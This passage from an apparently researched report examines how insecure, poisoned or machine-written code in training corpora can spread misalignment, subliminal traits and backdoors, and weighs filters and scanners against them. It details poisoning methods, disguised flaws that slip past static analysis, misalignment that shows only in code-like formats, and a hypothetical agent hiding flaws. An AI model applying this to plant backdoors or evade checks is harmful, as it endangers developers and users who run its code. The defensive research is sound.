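|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found the same gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. The same paper cites work in which ordinary prose transferred traits between model families more readily than numbers did. Code contains both natural language and formal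 text, so it might fall between the two, but the experiment on code with the cat-preferring teacher does not show whether it does.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt.

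Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so calling the whole phenomenon an artifact goes too far. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, increased transfer by adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student, which suggests that the signal depends on accidental features of the weights rather than on meaning. But nearly all of this work concerns harmless preferences, such as a liking for wolves, which are very different from a disposition to deceive users.

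### What happens when the data are diluted

In the experiments so far, nearly all the fine-tuning data came from one source, whereas a public corpus mixes code from millions of people and several companies' models.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on sets of 6,000 programs, varying the share that were insecure. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the programs were insecure. When the training data was health advice instead, 25% bad advice was enough. The internal feature linked to dubious characters was already more active at 5% insecure code, when the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

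Dubiński and colleagues found that such a test can miss misalignment. They mixed the insecure programs with ordinary, helpful conversations and asked the models the usual questions in two ways. With no special instructions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. In the second version, the team told the models to fill in a template and return each answer as a Python string.

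| Insecure share of the data | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% hardly reduced GPT-4o's misalignment in the code-like format, and some misalignment remained in models trained on only 5% insecure code. The ordinary conversations probably taught the models how to behave in ordinary conversation, while the insecure code still shaped their behavior in the code-like format. The models would have appeared safe in tests that used only chat questions.

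The team got a similar result with recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. Models trained on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes answered general questions normally but sometimes gave harmful advice when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. Bad examples may therefore keep more of their effect when mixed with good ones if they share a feature that the good ones lack.

Training on good data after the bad data worked much better. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, misalignment in the code-like format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 secure programs to bring their model's misalignment score close to zero, but they did not test it with the code-like format that exposed the problem in the other study.

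There is less evidence on how dilution affects subliminal learning through code. One teacher wrote all the programs in the cat experiment, so it did not test dilution. In the toy model, the effect shrinks in proportion to the teacher's share. If 1% of the student's code comes from the teacher and the rest matches the original sum of 2, the average target is 2.002, and b rises by 0.001 instead of 0.1. Real models may not follow this proportion, but the calculation gives no reason to expect the effect to persist despite dilution, as Dubiński and colleagues saw with insecure code.

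### Is there evidence from pretraining?

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen coding model that had not been trained as an assistant. It gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version, so the effect does not depend on earlier safety training. They warn that the exact figures are uncertain, because an answer written as a program can be both insecure and hostile. This was still concentrated fine-tuning after pretraining, and none of the experiments described here mixed insecure code into the pretraining data and followed the model through its later training.

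Tang and colleagues tested subliminal learning using copies of their models from different points in pretraining as teachers and students. When students trained on number sequences, transfer was weak in early copies and rose sharply in later ones. When students trained on all the teacher's next-token probabilities, those from the first 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps learned almost nothing from late teachers. Code that a model trains on early in pretraining therefore probably passes on little of the character of the model that wrote it.

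Ordinary code corpora contain many insecure programs. Mao and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, found about 0.5 high-risk alerts per thousand lines in both human and AI code. At that rate, roughly 1.3% of 25-line functions would contain one, assuming no function has two, and a corpus of hundreds of millions of files would hold far more than 6,000 flawed functions. If the number of flawed functions were all that mattered, most code models should already be misaligned. But the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, even in the code-like format. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data, but the model programs so well that it was almost certainly trained on a lot of flawed public code.

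This is good evidence that scattered, accidental flaws do not have the effect, at least after a company's usual later training. It is weaker evidence about code from a misaligned agent, which might have more flaws or more consistent ones.

### When an agent's code would matter more

The form of the data probably makes a large difference. The fine-tuning examples showed an assistant betraying a user, whereas a source file seldom shows what anybody asked for, so a flaw in it looks like a mistake. A pull request is more like the fine-tuning examples, especially after a developer has turned it into an exercise with a problem description and a solution, as the Qwen Team does. If an agent had hidden a flaw in the solution, the exercise would look much like one of the 6,000 tasks.

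The effect of insecure code also depends on when the model sees it. Good data worked best when it came after bad data, and insecure code in the initial crawl comes before all the later training. If the same code were among the last examples the model saw, little training would follow to correct its effect.

An agent's code might also have distinctive features, as the recipes with fish did. Agents leave instruction files and use recurring layouts, and one agent can account for hundreds of thousands of commits. A model could in principle learn to behave badly only in repositories with those features. This is a guess based on the recipes and the code-like format, and nobody has reported it in a model trained on public code.

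A misaligned agent that wrote sound programs could pass on its disposition only subliminally, which is much less likely through a public crawl. Developers usually pretrain a new model from fresh random weights, so it doesn't share a base with the agent, even if both have the same brand name. Public code also lacks the probabilities that the teacher model assigned to possible next tokens. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes these probabilities as a richer channel than the text alone. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of capabilities and backdoors, and one of its experiments gave student models the probabilities of up to 32 possible next tokens.

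Human editing and automatic formatting may remove more of the signal. Tang and colleagues cite experiments on larger models in which shuffling the teacher's numbers sharply reduced transfer. In their own small models, the frequencies of the numbers alone preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia family, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. A signal in code might therefore survive some rearrangement, but how much of it survives would probably depend on the model.

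Subliminal transfer is more plausible when a company fine-tunes a model on records of work by an agent built on the same base, because the data all come from that agent and little training may follow. Filtering out bad code would not prevent the transfer if the code in the records was good. Emergent misalignment can occur without a shared base or an attacker. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares insecure-code data to clean-label poisoning, in which every example looks acceptable on its own, but notes that the two have similar effects and different origins. Ordinary pollution could therefore have the same result as an attack if enough of it reached the model in the wrong form and late enough in training.

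## Checks that can keep bad code out of a corpus

Corpus builders can run several kinds of checks, from looking at the code's date to testing the behaviour of the finished model. Which checks are worth using depends on whether a builder wants to keep out machine-written code or bad code. A filter that kept only human-written code would discard a sound function by Claude Code and keep one from 2015 whose author forgot to check the user's input, while a filter that kept only good code would do the opposite.

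The main argument for excluding machine-written code is that tests of individual programs would miss some of its possible harms. Rare techniques may gradually disappear when models learn from other models' code. A model may also pick up another model's traits from code with nothing wrong in it, at least when the two share a base model.

The argument for removing bad code, whoever wrote it, is that people make mistakes too. Mao and colleagues found almost equal rates of high-risk alerts in human and AI code, and attackers can write poisoned files by hand. Developers who selected and tested synthetic code reported better models, so banning machine-written code would remove useful training material. Removing bad code is also more practical than removing machine-written code, because builders can't reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a file.

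### Date cutoffs

The easiest check is to exclude code written after a cutoff date. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) ends its "pre-LLM" period on 29 June 2021, when GitHub released a technical preview of Copilot. A corpus that stops there contains very little code from language models, but the cutoff doesn't remove earlier human mistakes or malicious code.

A model trained only on that corpus would have no data on libraries released after the cutoff, or on later changes to older ones, so its answers about them would be guesses. Spracklen and colleagues and Spira and colleagues both found that models get more names wrong for recent software than for older software. A strict cutoff could therefore keep false names out of the corpus and still increase the number the model produces. A builder could instead keep the old code as a human-written reserve and check newer code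 more strictly.

Anyone who filters code by date has to choose the right date. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compares the creation dates of GitHub repositories with the dates of the latest commits in the saved copies. In 26% to 31% of the repositories, depending on the sample, the latest commit came more than 30 days after creation, so an old repository may contain new code. A new repository may also contain old code, because people upload projects with years of history.

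Commit dates are better, but Git does not verify them, and a contributor can backdate a commit to 2019 by changing her computer's clock. The safest evidence of age is a copy that an archive such as Software Heritage made before the cutoff, because nobody outside the archive can backdate it.

### Marks in the commit history

For newer code, a corpus builder can look for the signatures that coding agents leave in commits. This takes more work than filtering files. The Stack v2 contains only the latest version of each file, so a builder using it would have to download each project's history and trace each line to the commit that added it.

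Many machine-written commits lack an agent's signature. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check. Models produced all 2,778 commits, but only 788 of them (28.4%) carry an agent's name. Early in the project, the agents ran on the developers' own machines and committed under the developers' names. A filter that relied on signatures would treat the other 1,990 commits as human work.

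*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examines repositories from three cohorts of a university prototyping course, with 181,555 commits before any filtering. No agent is listed as a co-author in any cohort, and students who mentioned AI did so in ordinary prose. Horikawa and colleagues report that the default setting for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases of Visual Studio Code. The number of commits that credit an AI tool can therefore rise or fall even when people use AI exactly as before.

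A signature can also be false. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that any contributor can type an agent's name into a commit message. If builders began to filter by signature, someone could do this to keep her own code out of training sets.

A standard for attribution would have to distinguish code that people wrote without AI from code whose origin nobody declared. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a convention from a programming course in which each commit message has a line beginning "Agent:", followed by the name of a tool or "none". A commit without the line counts as undeclared. Horikawa and colleagues want the makers of agents to record attribution when the agent commits, because nobody can recover a deleted signature.

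Such a standard would mostly help with careful users. Like the people who sent security reports to curl, programmers would probably stop admitting to AI use if doing so made maintainers less likely to merge their work.

### Forked and copied files

Most corpus builders remove near copies by comparing short signatures of files. This takes little compute for the amount it removes, which includes untouched forks and most clones of malware repositories. It does not test quality, so if a bad file has a hundred copies, one still stays in the corpus.

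Small differences in the similarity threshold matter. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) removed files with a similarity above 0.8 when building *AICD Bench*, a large test for detectors of machine-written code, whereas The Stack v2 used 0.7. In the earlier example of a 200-token file, a copy counts as new after seven scattered changes at 0.7, but after only five at 0.8. A lower threshold would catch more rewriting, but it would also discard different programs that share a lot of standard text.

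Builders also have to decide which copy of a duplicated file to keep. Both versions of The Stack favour starred repositories, and people can buy stars. Keeping the copy that was archived first would remove the advantage of buying stars and would often favour an original over a doctored fork. But the builder would lose later corrections, and a file that was malicious from the start would still get through.

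### Classifiers for machine-written code

A classifier needs only the code itself, without a signature or a date. Orel and colleagues tested how well classifiers work on unfamiliar code, using about two million samples, 77 models and nine programming languages. In their main test, they trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++, and tested them on other languages and other kinds of program. They scored each detector by averaging its results on human and machine-written code, with 1 as a perfect score.

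| Code in the test | Average score of the detectors |
|---|---|
| Familiar language, familiar kind of program | 0.63 |
| New language, familiar kind of program | 0.42 |
| Familiar language, new kind of program | 0.20 |
| New language, new kind of program | 0.21 |

Over the whole test, random guessing scored 0.46, and none of the trained detectors did better. Six of the simpler ones scored exactly 0.18, which appears to be the score for labeling everything machine-written. The best result, 0.62, came from a general-purpose Gemini model that reasoned step by step with no training for the task, but it was tested on a 5% sample of the data.

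Detectors also do worse on code from unfamiliar models. When they were tested on identifying the model family behind a piece of code, their average score fell from 0.149 for models they had trained on to 0.046 for new models from the same families. The best detector in that test wrongly labelled 47.6% of the code from StarCoder models as human, but only 0.6% of the code from OpenAI models. StarCoder models imitate human code closely because they learned mainly from public human code and some of them received little further training.

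Horikawa and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify whole commits made by agents. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, deleted the agents' signatures and trained detectors to find the agents' work. Given one commit by an agent and one by a person, the best detector gave the agent's the higher score 85.9% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, and just a third of those it flagged were theirs. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been agents' work, since the study counted every commit without an agent's signature as human.

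Most of the signal came from the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human one. A corpus builder who collects files has no commit messages, and with the code alone the figure drops from 85.9% to 71.6%. The detectors also became outdated quickly and did badly on agents they had not seen. One method based on word counts scored 52.4% on Claude Code, hardly better than chance, when its training data contained no Claude Code examples.

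The effect on a corpus depends on how much of it is machine-written. In another test by Orel and colleagues, the best detector wrongly flagged 23.3% of human code and let 2.8% of AI code pass as human. Suppose a builder applies it to a million files, half of them machine-written, and removes everything it flags:

| | Human-written files | Machine-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 500,000 | 500,000 |
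| Removed | 116,500 | 486,000 |
| Kept | 383,500 | 14,000 |

In a corpus that is half machine-written, the detector reduces the machine-written share to 3.5% but also removes almost a quarter of the human code. If only 6% of the files were machine-written, it would remove about 219,000 human files and 58,000 machine-written ones, so four out of five discarded files would be human. The error rates could also be much higher on new material. If the detector missed 30% of the code from newer models, 28% of the files kept from the half-and-half corpus would be machine-written.

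The human-written files lost to the filter would also tend to be unusual ones. Orel and colleagues examined the human code that every detector had flagged and concluded that it lay outside the typical patterns in the training data. Removing such code would undermine one of the filter's main purposes, preserving rare techniques. Classifiers are more useful for estimating the machine-written share of a large collection, as Daniotti and colleagues did, than for deciding which files to keep.

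### Compilation, tests and static analysis

The remaining checks look for bad code regardless of its author. Compiling or parsing a file takes little compute and finds broken syntax, but most harmful code compiles. Running a project's tests finds many more mistakes but takes far more work, because it requires an isolated container with the right packages installed. *DockSmith* reports working environments from just over 15,000 repositories, which is less than 0.01% of the number in The Stack v3. Most public code will therefore enter a corpus without anyone running it first.

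Tests also miss security flaws that don't change a program's results, such as fetching a web page over an encrypted connection without confirming the site's identity. Static analysis, which searches code for known mistakes without running it, can find the setting that causes this flaw, "verify=False". But static analysis cannot determine whether a programmer used the setting for a harmless trial on her own machine, forgot to change it back, or planted it so that models trained on the code would reproduce it.

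Filtering out every file with an alert would remove a lot of otherwise useful code. At the rate of high-risk alerts that Mao and colleagues found, up to one in ten 200-line files would contain one.

Attackers can also disguise a flaw. One poisoned example in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* hides the setting's value in a variable by writing "verify=flag_enc". The attack comes from the work of Yan, Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier. Such disguises got past five widely used analysis tools, including CodeQL, but language models now find many of the disguised flaws. In the paper's test, each model could name up to three flaws in each of 300 vulnerable programs, half disguised to get past static analysis and half disguised further to get past GPT-4.

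| Model that reviewed the code | Found, disguised from static analysis | Found, disguised from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 88.7% |

All 300 programs were vulnerable, so the results do not show how often these models would flag safe code. Whether a corpus builder could use them on hundreds of millions of files depends on that rate. The disguises were also designed to fool GPT-4, and an attacker today would test new ones against a newer model.

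### Registry lookups

A corpus builder can check the registry for every package name in the code. This takes little time. Each round of Churilov's check of 2,464 names took less than an hour and a half. But finding a name in the registry is only weak evidence that it is the right one.

Checking that a package exists doesn't catch an invented name that somebody has since registered, or a real package that is wrong for the task. Tim Schipper, a developer, gives an example of the second problem in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence* (2026). A model that needs to extract tables from PDF files may suggest installing "tabula" instead of the correct package, "tabula-py". The "tabula" package exists, but it formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012.

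Correct code can also fail the lookup. Code that uses Ember, a JavaScript framework, may import "@ember/service", which comes inside another package and has no npm entry of its own. In Python, import names can differ from package names, so the builder needs a list that matches them.

Comparing the package's registration date with the date of the code partly solves the problem. If the code is older than the package, the code's author cannot have meant that package. The check would catch the name react-codeshift, which was in public code for 89 days before Eriksen registered it.

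| Name in the code | Does it exist? | Is the package older than the code? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| react-codeshift, October 2025 | Yes, since January 2026 | No | Invented name |
| tabula, for PDF files | Yes | Yes | Wrong package |
| @ember/service | No | No package to compare | Correct import |

Churilov used this method on package names that models had generated. He found 186 of the names in the registries, so a plain lookup would have accepted all of them. In 161 cases the package was older than the model's answer, so the model had named a real package. In the other 25, somebody registered the name after the model had generated it.

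The comparison fails if the attacker registers the name before the code appears, which becomes more likely once models have repeated the name for a while. It also depends on the commit dates being genuine. On PyPI, Churilov had to use the oldest file still visible, which makes a package look newer than it is if its owner has deleted earlier files. Some mismatches have innocent causes, such as a company using its own package privately for a year before publishing it. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the name was invented.

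Other registry details can help with packages that pass both checks. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* treats a package as suspicious if its owner registered it within the previous 180 days and left the author field empty. It puts the chance that such a package's name is false at 30%, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement. Across 1,734 pieces of code, the rule flagged two packages that a lookup had accepted, and both may be legitimate. A corpus builder should count the 180 days back from the date of the code, because counting from the date of the check would miss packages that were new when the code was written but are now older than 180 days.

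The classifier in *Names Can Hurt* gets 82% of its signal from two facts, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. An attacker could fake both in a few minutes. Corpus builders should also consult the public lists of known malicious packages, because models still suggest some of the package names on them. Neither check catches "tabula", because somebody has to understand what the program is for.

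### Scanning the trained model

If poisoned files get through all these checks, a developer can still look for their effect in the finished model. CodeScan, the scanner in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs*, relies on a poisoned model's tendency to complete the insecure code it learned once it has written the first token, even without the trigger.

To use CodeScan, a developer first chooses a type of flaw and collects about 20 harmless, unfinished programs in which it could occur. CodeScan adds one token from the vocabulary to the end of each program, lets the model continue, and repeats this with the next token. It replaces variable names and values with placeholders, so continuations with the same structure count as alike. If one structure dominates, another language model checks whether it contains the flaw. The scan doesn't require access to the training data or the model's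 weights.

The main test used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about seven billion parameters. CodeScan flagged every poisoned model, though in about three cases it seems to have recovered the wrong piece of code. Its average false-alarm rate was 7.41%, or two of the 27 clean models, compared with 70.37% for BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary text. CodeScan took just under an hour on average.

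CodeScan's false-alarm rate is uncertain because it was tested on so few clean models. Even if the measured rate is right, scanning a hundred models, one of them poisoned, would produce about one true alarm and seven false ones. The developer also has to name the type of flaw in advance. The main test covered three types and a smaller one added two, but real attackers can choose from hundreds. When the researchers taught one model three differently written versions of the same flaw, CodeScan missed one version.

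The poisoned models were also easier targets for the scanner than a real one might be. In the main test, the researchers poisoned 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data and did not follow it with long training on clean data. In a separate test with as little as 0.2% of the data poisoned, the scanner often recovered the insecure code before the attack worked reliably. Neither test shows what would happen with a few hundred poisoned files in a pretraining corpus.

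A scan comes after the developer has paid for the training, but it can still help clean the corpus. CodeScan reports the insecure code it finds, and a developer who has kept the training data can search it for files with the same structure. Those files may contain only ordinary mistakes, since a model could learn the same habit from careless programmers, but they are still worth removing if the developer wants secure code.

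### What developers say they apply

The filters that developers have described publicly mostly target bad or repetitive code. The closest to a filter for AI authorship is The Stack v2's rule excluding pull requests and comments from bots, which does not apply to source files. Fifty purchased stars would raise a file's chance of entering The Stack v3 more than a co-author line from Claude Code would lower it. The companies behind the leading commercial models may apply stricter checks, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

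## Whether code is more exposed than prose

AI systems write a lot of web pages too, so developers of general language models face the same problem with prose. To compare the two, it helps to split exposure, meaning the harm a model is likely to suffer from bad or machine-written training data, into four factors:

exposure = m × s × w × h

The machine-written share of new material in a collection is m. The factor s is the rate at which filters keep that material divided by the rate at which they keep everything else in the collection, so it equals 1 if the two rates are equal. The collection's weight in the training mix is w, and the average harm per item is h.

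Nobody has measured all four factors for any model, so their product is an aid to reasoning and not an estimate. It also applies only to harms that depend on the share of bad data. A backdoor may need only a certain number of documents, in which case the number that gets through the filters matters more than their share.

### How much prose AI writes

The broadest estimate for prose comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

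Many of those pages are years old, so the share among new pages must be higher. FlowingData's *estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Dolezal and colleagues, who classified roughly 35% of the websites published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives the same figure for English pages that were in a July 2026 crawl and dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl are dated.

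| Material | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
| Web pages in English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| New Python functions by US contributors | December 2024 | 30.1% AI-written |
| GitHub projects started after August 2025 | 2026 | 71.8% with agent use, compatible with 4% to 69% of new lines |

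Estimates for prose disagree as much as those for code. According to The Next Web (2026), Pew found signs of AI in about 10% of all English pages, less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector. Part of the difference arises because Visokay and colleagues left out short or unreadable pages, which make up about 42% of the archive. If the detector flagged none of these pages in Pew's sample, leaving them out would raise Pew's figure from 10% to about 17%.

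Much of the remaining gap probably comes from Visokay and colleagues' correction for AI text the detector misses. They used labelled test texts to estimate how much it misses, and those texts may differ from ordinary web pages. They also ran a second detector on the English pages, but by their own calibration it did about as well as guessing. Their stated range of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore probably too narrow.

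The units also differ, since a whole page counts toward AI's share even if AI only edited it, while the Python study classified single functions. On these figures, AI's share of new code in late 2024 was close to its share of new websites half a year later. The share for code has probably moved ahead since then, because agents spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, while Visokay and colleagues cite a series in which the AI share of new English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. But nobody has measured new code and new prose in the same month with comparable methods, so m may still be similar for both.

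### What gets through selection

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment that an outsider posts on a web page would reach a training set. They found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and ran the usual processing steps. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open text corpus. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

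0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who skips pages without comments has a much better chance, about 4%, if the sites accept her posts.

An attacker who targets code does not need a page that accepts comments, because she can publish her own repository. Tu and colleagues' filters kept 3.98 billion of the 7.8 billion files that passed a first screening, or 51%. The filters in *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report by ByteDance's Seed team, were far stricter. Removing duplicates and files with syntax errors cut the raw data by about 98%, and a quality model then dropped roughly the worst tenth of the remaining files.

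The next table shows how many attempts an attacker would need on average to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that was enough to teach models to produce gibberish.

| Route | Chance of inclusion | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a random web page | 0.13% | about 190,000 |
| Comment on a page with a comment system | 4.0% | about 6,300 |
| Code file, at the average rate of Tu and colleagues | 51% | about 490 |
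| Code file, at *Seed-Coder*'s average rate | 1.8% | about 14,000 |

The rates for code are rough, because Tu and colleagues' rate leaves out files that the first screening rejected and *Seed-Coder* measures the volume of data, not the number of files. But an attacker who writes valid files that differ from one another would get far more than 1.8% of them through, since copies and syntax errors account for nearly all of that loss. Publishing code therefore looks like an easier way into a corpus than posting comments. An attacker's own website might also work better than comments, but Graf and colleagues did not test that.

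For accidental pollution, these low pass rates matter less than whether the filters treat machine-written material differently, because a filter that keeps 5% of everything leaves the machine-written share unchanged. In the comment experiment, 7.2% of documents with the original comments passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of those with poisoned comments. That would put s at about 0.76, but Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant.

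No comparable figure exists for machine-written code, though s may well be above 1. *Seed-Coder*'s quality model was trained to give higher scores to code with comments, consistent names and short functions with a clear purpose. Coding agents usually produce code with all of these features. Duplicate removal probably favours machine-written code too, because such code contains fewer copied lines.

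Corpus builders can reduce the amount of machine-written prose they collect by favouring prominent or institutional websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top group and 27.5% in the bottom group. It appeared on about 6% of pages on American government and university sites (.gov and .edu), compared with 29.5% on .com. Selecting code by GitHub stars does not seem to help in the same way, since every project in the sample with 71.8% agent use had at least ten stars.

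### Weight in the training mix

Source code made up 85% of the mixture for the largest StarCoder2 model, but most general models learn mainly from the web. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3. Developers of commercial models rarely publish the share of code in their training data, so that share is unknown for most of the models people use.

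To illustrate how much the weight matters, suppose (with invented numbers) that AI writes 40% of new code and 35% of new prose, and that s is 1.2 for code and 0.8 for prose.

| Training mix | Code, with h = 1 | Prose, with h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| General model: 20% code, 80% prose | 0.4 × 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.096 | 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.224 |
| Code model: 90% code, 10% prose | 0.4 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 0.432 | 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.028 |

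In the general model, prose contributes more than twice as much exposure as code, even though each token of code is more likely to be machine-written. If bad code did three times as much harm per item as bad prose, code's harm-weighted exposure would be 0.288, higher than that of prose. The harm per item could easily differ by more than that, so the comparison depends heavily on which harm one considers.

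The training data of code models can also include prose. The Seed team searched Common Crawl for pages related to programming, such as documentation and forum threads, and marked about 3% of the archive as candidate training data for its code model. A false claim in a tutorial can therefore reach a code model through web data even if no repository contains it.

### Why code could be more exposed

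Most public code is on a few hosting sites, and nearly every corpus described so far starts from GitHub. A crawler can collect most of the code there, including what strangers uploaded the day before. But this concentration also helps defenders. GitHub removed most of the repositories with fake-star campaigns, and PyPI took down Claude Mythos 5's package within about an hour. No company could remove a false claim in prose from every website that repeats it.

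Programmers also copy whole projects with one click. The false install command for react-codeshift spread this way, and the method of Tu and colleagues would keep about half of a group of such near copies. People copy prose too, and removing duplicate documents had no effect on the poisoned comments because each was on a different page. Copying is therefore a bigger problem for code only when a corpus builder removes duplicates loosely.

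Code also goes out of date quickly, whereas model developers can teach a model good English from pages written before 2022. News and law change too, but a model can often look up a recent event when someone asks about it, while an outdated programming habit affects code that nobody thought to check. Developers therefore need recent code, which comes from the period when agents write the most code.

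Some of this recent code enters late in training, when it may have more influence. *Seed-Coder* describes a second phase of pretraining that adds about 100 billion tokens of commit data from 140,000 repositories. Each repository needed at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of activity. These conditions exclude throwaway repositories but not active projects built with agents.

Bad code can also do harm without anyone believing it. A chatbot's false account of a battle does harm only if a reader believes it and acts on it. A command that a coding agent writes may run within seconds with the user's permissions, which can include access to files and passwords. This raises h for false package names and backdoors but makes little difference for lost quality.

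### Why code could be less exposed

The best argument against code being more exposed than prose is that a computer can run code. Song and colleagues discuss earlier work in which a correction step moves synthetic data back towards the real distribution, and they call execution the natural correction step for code. Most prose can't be checked this way. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes a project that selected prose with quality classifiers, but also checked code with a parser and ran some of it.

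The advantage is much smaller in practice because developers can run so little public code. Most files in a pretraining corpus are only parsed and given a quality score much like the one prose gets.

Code also has the advantage of version histories, whereas most web pages do not carry a publication date. But contributors can falsify a history, so it is more useful for sorting honest people's code than for catching an attacker.

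Archives preserve older human work of both kinds. Software Heritage keeps old code, and Common Crawl has saved web pages, including old prose, since 2008. These archives give code no advantage, and they probably protect prose better because old code loses its value faster.

Developers can also generate and test their own code, which makes them less dependent on new public code. But in Tu and colleagues' exercises, a model derives the task, the solution and the candidate tests from the same source file, so an error in that file could carry over to all three.

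### Lost quality and false package names

Code is probably less exposed than prose to a general loss of quality, as long as developers run much of the code they train on. They can do this in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where the data sets are small enough. In pretraining, code and prose are probably about equally exposed. FlowingData's abstract reports that online text varies less in meaning as AI text spreads, which could make later models less varied too, but it covers web pages, not models trained on them.

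Tests would not catch all the code that harms a model. *Train in Vain* proposes altering programs so that they still work but make worse training data. It reports that models fine-tuned on data with 10% altered programs performed substantially worse. With StarCoderBase, altering 1% was enough to cancel most of the benefit of fine-tuning. A check that only ran the altered programs would have accepted all of them.

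Code is clearly more exposed than prose to false package names. A model writing prose can also invent a web address that a stranger then registers, but opening a web page seldom gives the site's owner control of the reader's computer, while running an install command often gives a package's publisher that control. The danger comes partly from prose, because models also learn package names from documentation and tutorials. *Seed-Coder*'s first quality scores favoured documentation sites for their tidy formatting, until the developers adjusted for it. Anyone who registers an invented package name could exploit a similar bias by publishing tidy documentation.

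An invented package name is more dangerous than an ordinary false statement, but it is also easier to find before anyone registers it. A corpus builder can check the name against a registry and compare dates, which takes far less work than checking most factual claims in prose.

### Backdoors

Nearly all the evidence on poisoned pretraining data comes from prose. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that poisoning only 0.001% of the pretraining data was enough to make a model produce gibberish, and that the effect survived later training. With code, researchers have mostly poisoned fine-tuning data instead, so a higher success rate for either code or prose is weak evidence that it is more exposed.

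Graf and colleagues tried a subtler attack on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They added a small amount of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to favour that company too. Later training on clean instructions left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in the 709-million-parameter model. By contrast, the agent backdoor described earlier worked better in larger models and hardly weakened during later training.

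Both teams poisoned web text, so the distinction between code and prose cannot explain why their results differ. As with the other backdoors, the difference may depend on whether the later training covered the planted behaviour.

Many developers also have a model rewrite their data before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. A flaw planted in code could also survive, since a rewritten exercise is supposed to keep the original program's logic, but no one seems to have tested this.

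It is unclear whether backdoors are easier to plant through code than through prose. Getting a code file into a training corpus seems easier than getting prose in, but teaching a model to write a plausible flaw in the right place seems harder than teaching it to produce gibberish. A successful backdoor in a coding agent would usually do more damage, because the agent can run what it writes.

### Altered conduct

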